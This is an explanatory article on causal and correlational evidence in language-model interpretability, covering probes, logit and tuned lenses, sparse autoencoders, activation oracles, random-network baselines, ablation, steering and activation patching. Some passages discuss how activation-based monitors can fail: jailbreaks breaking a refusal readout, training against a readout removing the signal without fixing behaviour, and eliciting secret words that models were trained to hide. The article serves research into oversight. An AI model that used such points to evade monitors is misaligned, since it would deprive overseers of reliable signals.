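# Causal and correlational evidence about what happens inside language models

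## Internal states of a language model and three kinds of question about them

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. A language model computes many other numbers on the way to these probabilities, and interpretability research tries to use these intermediate numbers to explain the model's behaviour. Researchers claim, for example, that an internal representation of desperation changes how a model acts, or that a reasoning step the model never writes down leads to its answer.

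Some evidence for claims about a language model's internal states is correlational, meaning that researchers record the numbers inside the model and find that a pattern among them goes together with a behaviour. Other evidence is causal, meaning that researchers change those numbers and see whether the behaviour changes too. The two kinds of evidence address different questions but are easy to confuse.

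### What a model computes

Text enters a model as tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors up through a stack of layers. The vector that runs upward at one token position is the residual stream. A layer does not replace it. It computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write, leaving out a rescaling step, as

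$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after that layer's attention output has been added. The stream at any point is therefore the sum of the original token vectors and everything the layers have added so far.

The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel and carry information from one token position to another. For each token, a head computes three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The better one token's query matches another token's key, the more of the second token's value the head copies to the first token's position. The second part of the layer, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. It expands the stream into a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function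 to each number (setting negative values to zero, for instance), and compresses the list again. The entries of the longer list are the MLP's neurons.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives probabilities. The program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Only the draw is random. For a fixed text, the weights (the numbers set by training) determine every logit.

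An activation is the set of numbers that a model computes at one layer and one token position while processing a text. Early researchers looked for concepts in single neurons, but many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, so researchers now more often look for a direction, which is a vector in the space of possible activations. They measure the concept by how far an activation extends along that direction. In an example with two coordinates, measuring along the direction (0.6, 0.8) requires both coordinates of the activation. The activation (3, 4) extends 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 along it, while (4, −3) extends 0.

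The usual explanation for such mixed neurons is superposition. Researchers propose features, which are directions or other learned units, as elements of what a model represents. The superposition hypothesis is that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles, so each neuron takes part in many features. Barez and colleagues call this a hypothesis because mixed neurons can also arise when a model has enough neurons for all its features. They also list cases in which no single direction describes a concept well.

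### Complete access and what it leaves unexplained

Anyone who has a language model's weights can record every activation on any text, and can also overwrite any activation and let the rest of the computation continue. Few scientists have this much control over what they study. Neuroscientists can alter parts of a brain with drugs, electrical stimulation, gene knockouts or light, but they cannot return a brain to the exact state it was in a minute ago and rerun it with one quantity changed, which is routine with a language model. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, say that the possibility of causal intervention opens neural networks to rigorous study in a way that the human brain is not. But people who use a model through a company's interface usually see little besides its outputs.

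In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner point out that even a complete mathematical description of a language model as one giant function would explain nothing about its behaviour in a particular context. They use the term "re-description fallacy" for answering a question about causal organisation with "it multiplies matrices" or "it predicts the next token".

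Researchers who have a network's weights can compute the effect of changing any single number inside it. One run of the model shows what happens to the logits on a certain prompt when one entry of one activation is set to zero. One could fairly object, then, that they don't need causal theory, which is mostly for people who cannot see the mechanisms. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) remarks in passing that a scientist who had the mechanisms could simply compute or simulate any causal answer. But the questions that interest people are about desperation, harm or refusal, and the weights don't show which combinations of numbers deserve those names, or which of the many dependencies an explanation can leave out. Researchers therefore want a coarser causal account that is still a faithful simplification of the full one, an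 aim Saphra and Wiegreffe discuss under the name of causal abstraction.

### Present, making a difference, part of a mechanism

Claims in this field usually link a nameable behaviour to an internal state that supposedly underlies it. We call such a pair a phenomenon. One example is a model's refusal to help build a weapon, paired with an internal state that has a high value along some direction just before the reply begins. People make at least three different claims about such pairs and often conflate them.

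The weakest claim is that the state is present, meaning that the activations carry information about refusal that some readout (a method that infers content from activations without changing them) can recover. Information in this sense only has to be decodable, which is an easy condition to meet. Millière and Buckner compare it to throwing block letters into a pond. Good enough equipment might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word.

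A stronger claim is that the model would behave differently if the state were different. This claim rests on a view of causation that the philosopher James Woodward developed most fully. As Millière and Buckner state it, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while all other variables stay fixed. The relation runs one way, so pushing down a barometer's needle doesn't bring rain even though a falling barometer goes with a coming storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses the objection that theories of this kind are circular, since intervening is itself a way of causing something. It also attributes the differing verdicts on these theories inside and outside philosophy to different aims, and a researcher who wants a test for causes can accept a circularity that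 would trouble a philosopher who wants a definition.

The strongest claim is that the state is part of a known mechanism. Supporting it requires an account of which states affect which others, and how, to produce the behaviour. A much-cited partial example is the explanation of how a model continues "ABABA" with "B". Some attention heads locate an earlier "A", others attend to the token that came after it, and together they favour "B". The strictest standard some researchers set is a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this explanation does not meet that standard, because it leaves out how the model detects the repeating pattern and how it gets from the attended token to its prediction.

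Barez and colleagues consider showing that an intervention changes a behaviour a much weaker result than identifying the mechanism. Calling a paper "mechanistic" does little to show which result it has, because Saphra and Wiegreffe find four uses of the word. These range from a narrow one, which requires causal mechanisms and excludes work that only correlates activations with inputs or outputs, to one that covers all interpretability research.

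The word "represents" is also ambiguous. Millière and Buckner adopt a philosophical standard under which a state represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, influences behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and can get the feature wrong. For example, a state that represents harm must be able to indicate harm in a harmless request. By this standard, to say that a state represents a feature is to say more than that the information is present, but less than what mechanism uses it.

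### Pearl's three rungs

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about cause and effect into a hierarchy, often pictured as a ladder. Its rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual, which Bareinboim and colleagues call seeing, doing and imagining. "What does this symptom reveal about the disease?" is a question about association. "Will taking an aspirin cure my headache?" is a question about an intervention. "Did the aspirin stop yesterday's headache?" is a counterfactual question, because it is about what would have happened in that one case without the pill.

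*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the ladder to language models, with refusal as its running example. For a set of prompts, let $y = 1$ where the model refuses and $y = 0$ where it complies, and let $h$ be the internal state under study at a given layer. The associational question is whether $h$ helps to predict refusal, that is, whether $p(y \mid h)$ differs from $p(y)$. If it does, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it, because something earlier in the network may influence both $h$ and the refusal.

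On the next rung the experimenter sets the state instead of observing it. The notation $do(h := \tilde h)$ means replacing $h$ with a chosen value $\tilde h$ and leaving the rest of the computation intact, and the question is whether $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$ differs from the baseline $p(y)$. Suppose that the only thing influencing both the state and the refusals is the topic of the prompt, $c$. The two probabilities, writing $do(h)$ for short, then come apart as follows:

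$$p(y \mid h) = \sum_c p(y \mid h, c)\,p(c \mid h) \qquad\qquad p(y \mid do(h)) = \sum_c p(y \mid h, c)\,p(c)$$

Observation weights each topic by how common it is among prompts that happen to have that value of $h$, whereas intervention weights it by how common it is among all prompts, because the experimenter sets $h$ to that value for every prompt.

A direction in a model's activations can predict refusal well without affecting it. Suppose half of the prompts concern weapons, and the model refuses 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. Activations have a high value along a certain direction on 90 per cent of the weapons prompts and 10 per cent of the others. Within each topic, a high value is no more common among refusals than elsewhere, and no later part of the model depends on the direction. The model then refuses 82 per cent of the prompts with a high value (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1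 × 0.1), against 50 per cent overall, but forcing the value high on every prompt leaves the overall refusal rate at 50 per cent. If later layers did rely on the direction, the 82 per cent could be the same, while forcing the value high could change the overall rate considerably.

According to Joshi and colleagues, if the intervention changes the refusal rate, the result shows that intervening at this place affects refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that this is the model's only refusal mechanism, because other routes through the network may also lead to refusal. It also does not show that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

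The counterfactual question is about a single run. In that run, the prompt was $x_0$, the model's state was $h_0$, and the model gave harmful help, $y_0$. The question is which other state $\tilde h$ would have made the model refuse the same prompt, so that $y_{h \leftarrow \tilde h}(x_0)$ is a refusal. A correct answer shows that changing the state from $h_0$ to $\tilde h$ would have caused a refusal in that run. Extending this claim to other prompts requires a further model of how the variables depend on each other.

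Researchers disagree somewhat about what it takes to answer a counterfactual question about a model. Joshi and colleagues imagine a model that reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and outputs "Paris", and ask what it would have output if its layer-5 activation had been the one it computes for "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's method for answering such questions has three steps: use the observed run to infer the unobserved factors that helped produce it, change the activation, then compute forward with those factors held fixed. In Joshi and colleagues' view, activation patching, the standard way of swapping in a state from another input, performs only the second step.

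This seems too strict for the logits after one fixed prompt, because the weights determine everything that follows from the swap and there is no unobserved factor to infer. The difficulty is real once the model has sampled words at random, since a rerun with an altered state mixes the effect of the alteration with the effect of a new random draw. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) address this by treating sampling as adding a random number from the standard Gumbel distribution to each logit and taking the token with the highest total, which reproduces the model's probabilities exactly. They then infer random numbers that fit the text the model produced, alter the model, and generate again with the same numbers.

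Their method relies on an assumption about how the draw works that no experiment on the model can check. Different accounts of the draw can imply the same results for every intervention but different answers about what this particular text would have been. Ravfogel and colleagues defend their choice by its simplicity and by precedent in research on decision-making. When they applied the method to GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b, two openly available models, they found that common interventions had side effects. For instance, changes aimed at gender also altered completions unrelated to gender.

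Questions about whether a state is present belong on the first rung of the ladder, and questions about whether it makes a difference belong on the second, or on the third when the claim is about a single run. Questions about mechanism don't fit on any one rung, because answering them takes many causal results and reasons to reject rival explanations of those results. Joshi and colleagues warn that evidence from one rung does not support claims on the next. This is close to a theorem for systems known only through data, since Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for almost all systems of causal mechanisms, data from a lower rung leave questions on a higher one open. Researchers who have a model's weights can get past this limit by intervening on the model, but a study that only records activations is still subject to it.

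Joshi and colleagues used language models, with some human checking, to compare the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5 per cent used wording that can be read as a stronger causal claim than the method supports. For 12.4 per cent the gap was two rungs, typically because a readout result was described with the verb "encodes". The overall figure falls to 47 per cent when conventional verbs and set phrases such as "the circuit" are excused, and the coders agreed only moderately about how strong a given wording was. The count also doesn't measure whether the findings are sound, since authors often write "encodes" when they mean only "is decodable from".

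## What a readout shows: information that is present

A property is decodable from a model's activations if a readout can recover it on new texts better than a guess that ignores the activations. Whether a property counts as decodable depends on the texts and on how flexible a readout researchers allow. With no limit on flexibility, decodability means very little. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if activations preserve the whole input, a flexible enough readout with enough training data can learn any task from them. For example, a readout that includes a chess engine could "decode" the best move from activations that preserve a described position, even if the model cannot play chess.

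### Four kinds of readout

A linear probe is the simplest readout that needs training. Researchers label a set of texts, or single words in them, with the property of interest, such as part of speech. They run the model on the texts, record the activation $h$ at one layer for each labelled item, and fit

$$p(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

Here $A$ has one row per label, and softmax is the same step that turns a model's logits into probabilities. Fitting changes only $A$ and $b$, while the model's weights stay fixed. Researchers judge the probe by its accuracy on labelled texts not used in the fitting. With two labels, the difference between the rows of $A$ is a direction, and the probe's choice of label depends on whether the activation extends far enough along it. According to Barez and colleagues, this kind of work flourished between 2016 and 2019 and found many kinds of information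 present in activations.

The logit lens needs neither labels nor training. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, took the residual stream partway up GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and applied the step that normally comes only after the last layer:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell))$$

The matrix $W_U$ turns the stream into logits, and norm is a rescaling. This gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every layer. In a 48-layer GPT-2, early layers often gave nonsense, middle layers gave plausible words, and later layers converged on the final prediction. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top continuation was at one point "oreceptor" and only later "oregressive".

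The logit lens works only if the layers share a coordinate system. As nostalgebraist notes, a network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same outputs, but the lens would then show gibberish. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found the lens unreliable on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and introduced a tuned lens that adds a trained correction for each layer. Even a clear result shows only which token ranks first at that layer, and later layers can change it. After "model with 175", for example, the top token was "million" at some layers, but later layers replaced it with a comma.

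A sparse autoencoder looks for features without labels. It is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of $z$ is the strength of that feature in this activation. The function $f$ sets many entries to zero. The standard training objective is to minimise

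$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1\right]$$

The squared term penalises errors in rebuilding the activation. The other term adds up the feature strengths, so a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active. The objective does not depend on what later layers do with the activation. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on activations of 2,304 numbers each from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model.

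Nobody can describe that many features by hand, so researchers have another language model do it. Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 passages on which a feature was most active and asked for a short description. A second copy then used the description to predict which of 100 passages activated the feature. The description's score is the share of correct predictions. Half of the passages activated the feature, so guessing scores about 0.5. A high score means that the description predicts when the feature is active, whether or not any later layer uses the feature.

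The newest readouts produce sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train a copy of a model to answer questions about activations. They put placeholder tokens in front of a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" and, in an early layer of the oracle, add a recorded activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $g$ at each placeholder, scaled to the same length:

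$$g' = g + \lVert g\rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The roughly one million training examples all have known answers. Each is a question about a model's hidden instructions, a yes-or-no question about a text, or a request for the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need known answers. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards accurate rebuilding. This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. The researchers keep them readable mainly by first training both copies on summaries of ordinary text. The descriptions usually get the general theme of a text right, but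 they contain some false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, for example, they may mention a king who isn't in it.

A correct description may also tell us little about the model under study, because the describing model could reconstruct the input text from the activation and then answer from its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that a model given only the text matched or beat describing models on a common set of test questions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that, under its definitions, a describing model can outperform a reader of the transcript only on information that isn't in the transcript, such as secrets that developers trained into the model under study.

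Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. This is good evidence that the word could sometimes be decoded from the activations, but it doesn't show which part of the activations produces the hints.

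### A network with two copies of its input

A very small network is enough to separate being decodable from being used. Its input $x$ is 0 or 1, it copies the input into two hidden units, and its output reads only one of them:

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = x, \qquad y = h_1$$

A probe on $h_2$ recovers the input and predicts the output perfectly. Yet setting $h_2$ to 0, 1 or 50 never changes the output, whereas setting $h_1$ to the opposite value changes it every time. Recording more activations would not reveal this difference, because the two units have the same value on every input. A linear probe fitted to both units, with the usual penalty on large weights, would weight them equally.

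Large models have plenty of room for copies of information that no later layer reads. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so information can stay there long after the last layer that reads it, unless a later layer cancels it.

### From decodable to used

People often go straight from "X is decodable here" to "the model uses X here". Written out, the argument has more steps than that:

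1. A readout recovers X from the activations at this layer, on texts outside its training set.
2. So the activations carry information about X itself.
3. Later layers read that information.
4. What they read changes the behaviour.
5. So the model uses X here to produce the behaviour.

A readout experiment directly supports only the opening statement. Even the claim that the activations carry information about X itself can be wrong, because the probe may have learned the task on its own. For example, a part-of-speech probe might identify each word and memorise its usual tag. The labels may also correlate with something other than X. If the harmful requests in a training set are mostly about weapons and the harmless ones mostly about cooking, a probe trained to detect harm may detect topic instead.

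Even if the activations carry X and X predicts the behaviour, X may not influence the behaviour. A common cause can produce both, as the topic of the prompt did in the earlier refusal example. Or X may be present in the stream, like $h_2$, without anything downstream using it.

### Control tasks and properties a task does not need

Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks to detect probes that learn the task themselves. They used ELMo, a language model with a pre-transformer design, and a standard set of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word one random tag for all contexts, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can do well on these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

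A linear probe reached 97.2 per cent accuracy on the real tags and 71.2 per cent on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A more flexible probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3 per cent on the real tags and 92.8 per cent on the random ones. Its selectivity was only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy on the real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced accuracy.

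Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because each word's identity is easier to read from it.

The control-task method assumes that activations contain nothing that helps with random labels, so any success on them is due to the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption after finding that the probe ranked most selective in its other tests was the least selective on a control task. The objection seems right to me, because activations do carry word identity, so a high control score partly reflects the model. Selectivity is therefore a rough guide to how much a probe memorises,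 but it can still be useful.

Researchers now adapt control tasks to more specific confounds. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the success labels among states at the same position, so that only position remained informative. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in a Llama model with 8 billion weights and 0.263 in a Qwen model with 7 billion, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

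High selectivity still doesn't show that a model needs the property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, using data in which a chosen property could not help. In one experiment, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not distinguish one answer from another. A probe for tense reached 82.8 per cent accuracy on one such network and 82.9 per cent on the same kind of network trained on equally many ordinary pairs. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

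Much of this information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors, both figures fell to about 63 per cent, still above chance. They also built an artificial task that depended only on the first letter of each string, and inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the irrelevant "c" well above chance, though less well in smaller networks. All of these networks were small and predated the transformer, but one clear case is enough to show that a network does not necessarily use the information a probe can decode from it.

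Researchers have to intervene to find out whether a model uses a property. In amnesic probing, for instance, they remove the property from the activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found places in its brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it ran a great many statistical tests without correcting for their number. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, recommend an equivalent check for language models: apply the same readout to networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, and see how much it finds. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the probe's score on the trained model and $T_b$ its score on the $b$-th of $B$ random networks, then

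$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

estimates how often a random network would do as well as the trained one.

One study tested probes on BERT, an older Google language model, by comparing it with 100 random versions of the network. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but the test could not distinguish trained BERT from the random versions at any layer. For parts of speech, the test distinguished the two only at the middle layers. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already available from the individual words and survives a pass through random layers.

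Their remaining test examined evidence that language models contain a map of the world. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small open model, as it processed the place names. Using only the model's word vectors, before any layer had acted on them, the probe explained about 45 per cent of the variation in the coordinates ($R^2$ of about 0.45). Random layers reduced $R^2$ to about 0.38 by the end of the network. Trained layers did slightly better than random ones, and in the final layers the difference was far too large to be chance. So the trained layers add some spatial information, but most of what the probe finds is already in the word vectors.

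*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar check on sparse autoencoders. The researchers trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on the same models with random weights. Another language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored the descriptions. Scores for the trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but the random networks scored lower in the smallest. When the researchers fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each word's vector, scores fell nearly to chance, so the scoring detects a complete lack of structure.

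Features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, while those in the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. Heap and colleagues suggest that language may already have the sparse structure that autoencoders are designed to find, and that random layers preserve it. If so, the features of a random network are real features of the text, but a high description score does not distinguish them from features that the model learned to compute.

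Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. They compared fully trained autoencoders with versions that had random directions, or random rules for when each feature becomes active. The scores they highlight are close:

| Measure | Fully trained | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (share of variance) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
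| Predicting a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is an intervention test. It measures, for example, whether swapping feature values changes the model's output for Paris's country to Japan while its output for the language spoken there remains French.

The baseline that comes closest to full training on reconstruction and editing is a lenient one. Its directions start out random but can move during training as long as their cosine similarity to the starting direction stays at 0.8 or more, so training can determine up to 36 per cent of a direction's squared length. With fixed random directions, reconstruction fell to 0.58 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62. With random activation rules, only about 30 per cent of features had description scores above 0.7. Training therefore improves autoencoders on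 these measures, but not on predicting a concept from a single feature, where fixed random directions reached 0.70, the same as full training. With tens of thousands of features, almost any concept will match some of them by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 directions active at a time and some far more common than others. Three of four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth design recovered 43 per cent, and 99.9 per cent when all directions were equally common. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well whether or not it finds the true features.

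### When a correlation is enough

Someone who only wants to predict what a model will do can often ignore these problems. A probe that flags dangerous requests can be useful even if no later layer uses the direction it relies on. Ravichander and colleagues accept this use of probes because, when another system will work with the activations, the information in them matters however it got there. Readouts are also an easy way to generate hypotheses, and Méloux and colleagues exempt such exploratory work from their proposed standards.

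But a correlation can change when conditions change. In the refusal example, where half of the prompts concerned weapons, the model refused 82 per cent of the prompts with a high value along the direction. If weapons prompts fall to a tenth of the total and nothing else changes, it refuses 50 per cent of them. A jailbreak could cut refusals of weapons prompts from 90 to 10 per cent without affecting the direction. The model would then refuse 10 per cent of high-value prompts in either mix, and a monitor that predicted refusal from a high value would be wrong about the other 90 per cent.

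Training against a readout can also break the correlation. If developers penalised the two-copies network for high values of $h_2$, training could remove that copy without changing the output. The monitored value would then fall even though the network's behaviour had not improved. A readout of $h_1$ would be harder to defeat, because lowering $h_1$ changes the output. However, a larger network might learn to route the same information through another unit.

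An accurate probe also may not give researchers a way to control a model's behaviour. Joshi and colleagues point to highly accurate linear probes whose directions did not reliably change behaviour when researchers used them for steering. Researchers who want to change or explain a model's behaviour need to test what happens when they change its internal state.

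## What an intervention shows: the effect of changing a state

An intervention is a deliberate change to an activation partway through a run of the model. The model processes a prompt as usual up to a chosen layer and token position, a program overwrites the activation there, and the remaining layers compute from the new value. The researcher then compares the output with that of an unedited run on the same prompt. If $h$ is the activation, $\tilde h$ its replacement, and $M(x)$ a number computed from the output on prompt $x$, such as a logit, the effect is

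$$e(x) = M(x;\ do(h := \tilde h)) - M(x)$$

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) organises its survey of the field around this quantity, with the sign reversed. Interventions differ mainly in how the researcher chooses $\tilde h$.

### Cutting a state off from its usual causes

In an ordinary run, the prompt determines the activation, so anything in the prompt that affects both the activation and the output can make them vary together, as the topic did in the refusal example. In an intervention, the experimenter chooses the activation's value instead. The edited and unedited runs have the same prompt, weights and activations at every earlier layer, so any difference between their logits comes from the edit.

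Some interventions add to an activation instead of replacing it, so the edited value still depends on the prompt. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) writes them as $do(h \leftarrow h + \Delta h)$. Comparing the runs with and without the edit is still sound, because they differ only by $\Delta h$.

The choice of what to change can still introduce confounding. A direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts may track the topic of weapons rather than harm, like the harm probe that detects topic. If adding this direction makes the model refuse more often, the direction caused the increase, but it would be wrong to call this an effect of harm.

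### Ablation and projection

Ablation removes a state or replaces it with an uninformative value. Millière and Buckner call it the simplest intervention on a neural network. Early connectionist researchers disabled units at random and found that performance usually declined gradually. Researchers now ablate chosen components, and they have to decide what to put in their place:

$$\tilde h = 0 \qquad\quad \tilde h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(x_i) \qquad\quad \tilde h = h(x'),\ \ x' \text{ drawn at random}$$

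Zero, mean and resampled ablation can give different results. Suppose a neuron has the value 10 on every prompt and later layers depend on that constant. Zero ablation changes the output and mean ablation does not, but neither removes any information about the prompt, because the neuron carried none. If a neuron's value is instead 5 on half of the prompts and −5 on the other half, its mean is 0, so zero and mean ablation both insert the same value, one the neuron never has in normal use. Resampling inserts a normal value, but half of the time it is the value the neuron already had, so the average effect is only half that of flipping it. Mueller and colleagues warn that the choice of ablation method significantly affects which components appear influential.

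Projection removes one direction $w$ from an activation and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

With $w$ = (0.6, 0.8), the activation (5, 5) has a component of 7 along the direction. Subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose component along the direction is 0. Zero may not be a neutral value here either. If the component is normally 4 on harmless prompts and 10 on harmful ones, projection sets both to 0, which is further from 10 than the usual harmless value of 4.

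Information about a property usually lies along more than one direction. Iterative nullspace projection therefore trains a linear classifier for the property, projects out the directions that classifier uses, and trains another on what remains, repeating these steps until a new classifier does no better than guessing the most common label.

### Steering

Steering adds a multiple of a direction $v$ to the activations:

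$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v$$

The researcher chooses the direction, the layer, the token positions and the strength $\alpha$. One common direction is the average activation on texts that show a behaviour minus the average on texts that do not. Another is the weight vector of a linear probe. Steering along it directly tests whether a direction useful for reading a property is also useful for changing the output.

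Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, ran this test on six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion weights, at eight points in their training. Probes recovered the target variable almost perfectly in every model from the earliest point tested, with scores of at least 0.99 where guessing gives 0.5. Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations and measured the change in the correct answer's logit relative to its best competitor. Random directions of the same length, added at the same place, provided the comparison:

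$$z = \frac{e - \mu_{\text{random}}}{\sigma_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{random}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{random}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the effects of the random directions. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, the probe's direction did no better or worse than random directions ($z$ between −2 and 2). In four it made the answers worse, and in one it improved them ($z$ = 2.49). About two of 48 such tests would fall outside this range by chance, so the single improvement is weak evidence.

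The experiment tested gentle steering at one layer and along one direction. The standard push had a length of 1, while the activations' extent along the probe's direction grew up to 57-fold with training and model size, so the same push became relatively smaller. Xun reports that the effects stayed flat across the strengths tested, but a different direction, or edits at several layers, might still work on the same models.

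### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a model's internal state on one input with its state on another. The online notes *Causal Interventions* work through a standard type of example. It uses a prompt such as "John and Mary reached the shop, and John handed a drink to", where the likely next word is "Mary". A second, corrupted prompt changes the right answer to "John" by ending with "Mary handed a drink to" instead. The measure is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

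Suppose this difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one. The researcher records the output of one attention head on the clean prompt, runs the model on the corrupted prompt, and overwrites that head's output with the recorded one. The difference rises to 2. The share of the gap that the patch recovers is

$$\frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{2 - (-1)}{3 - (-1)} = 75\%$$

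The figure depends heavily on the measure. Suppose the logits for Mary and John were 15 and 12 on the clean prompt, 14 and 15 on the corrupted one, and 14 and 12 after the patch. The same run then gives four different answers:

| Measure | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary's logit minus John's | 3 | −1 | 2 | 75% |
| Probability of Mary, if only the two names are possible | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 90% |
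| Mary ranks above John (1 = yes) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Mary's logit alone | 15 | 14 | 14 | 0% |

The patch worked entirely by making John less likely. A researcher who tracked only Mary's logit would have concluded that the head was irrelevant.

The choice of corrupted prompt matters just as much. Suppose the head's output indicates only whether the first or the second name is repeated. In the clean prompt, the first name is repeated. If the corrupted prompt is "Tom and Anna reached the shop, and Tom handed a drink to", the first name is repeated there too. The information in the head's output is then the same on both prompts, so patching it recovers nothing, and the head would score 0 instead of the 75 per cent it scores with the other corrupted prompt.

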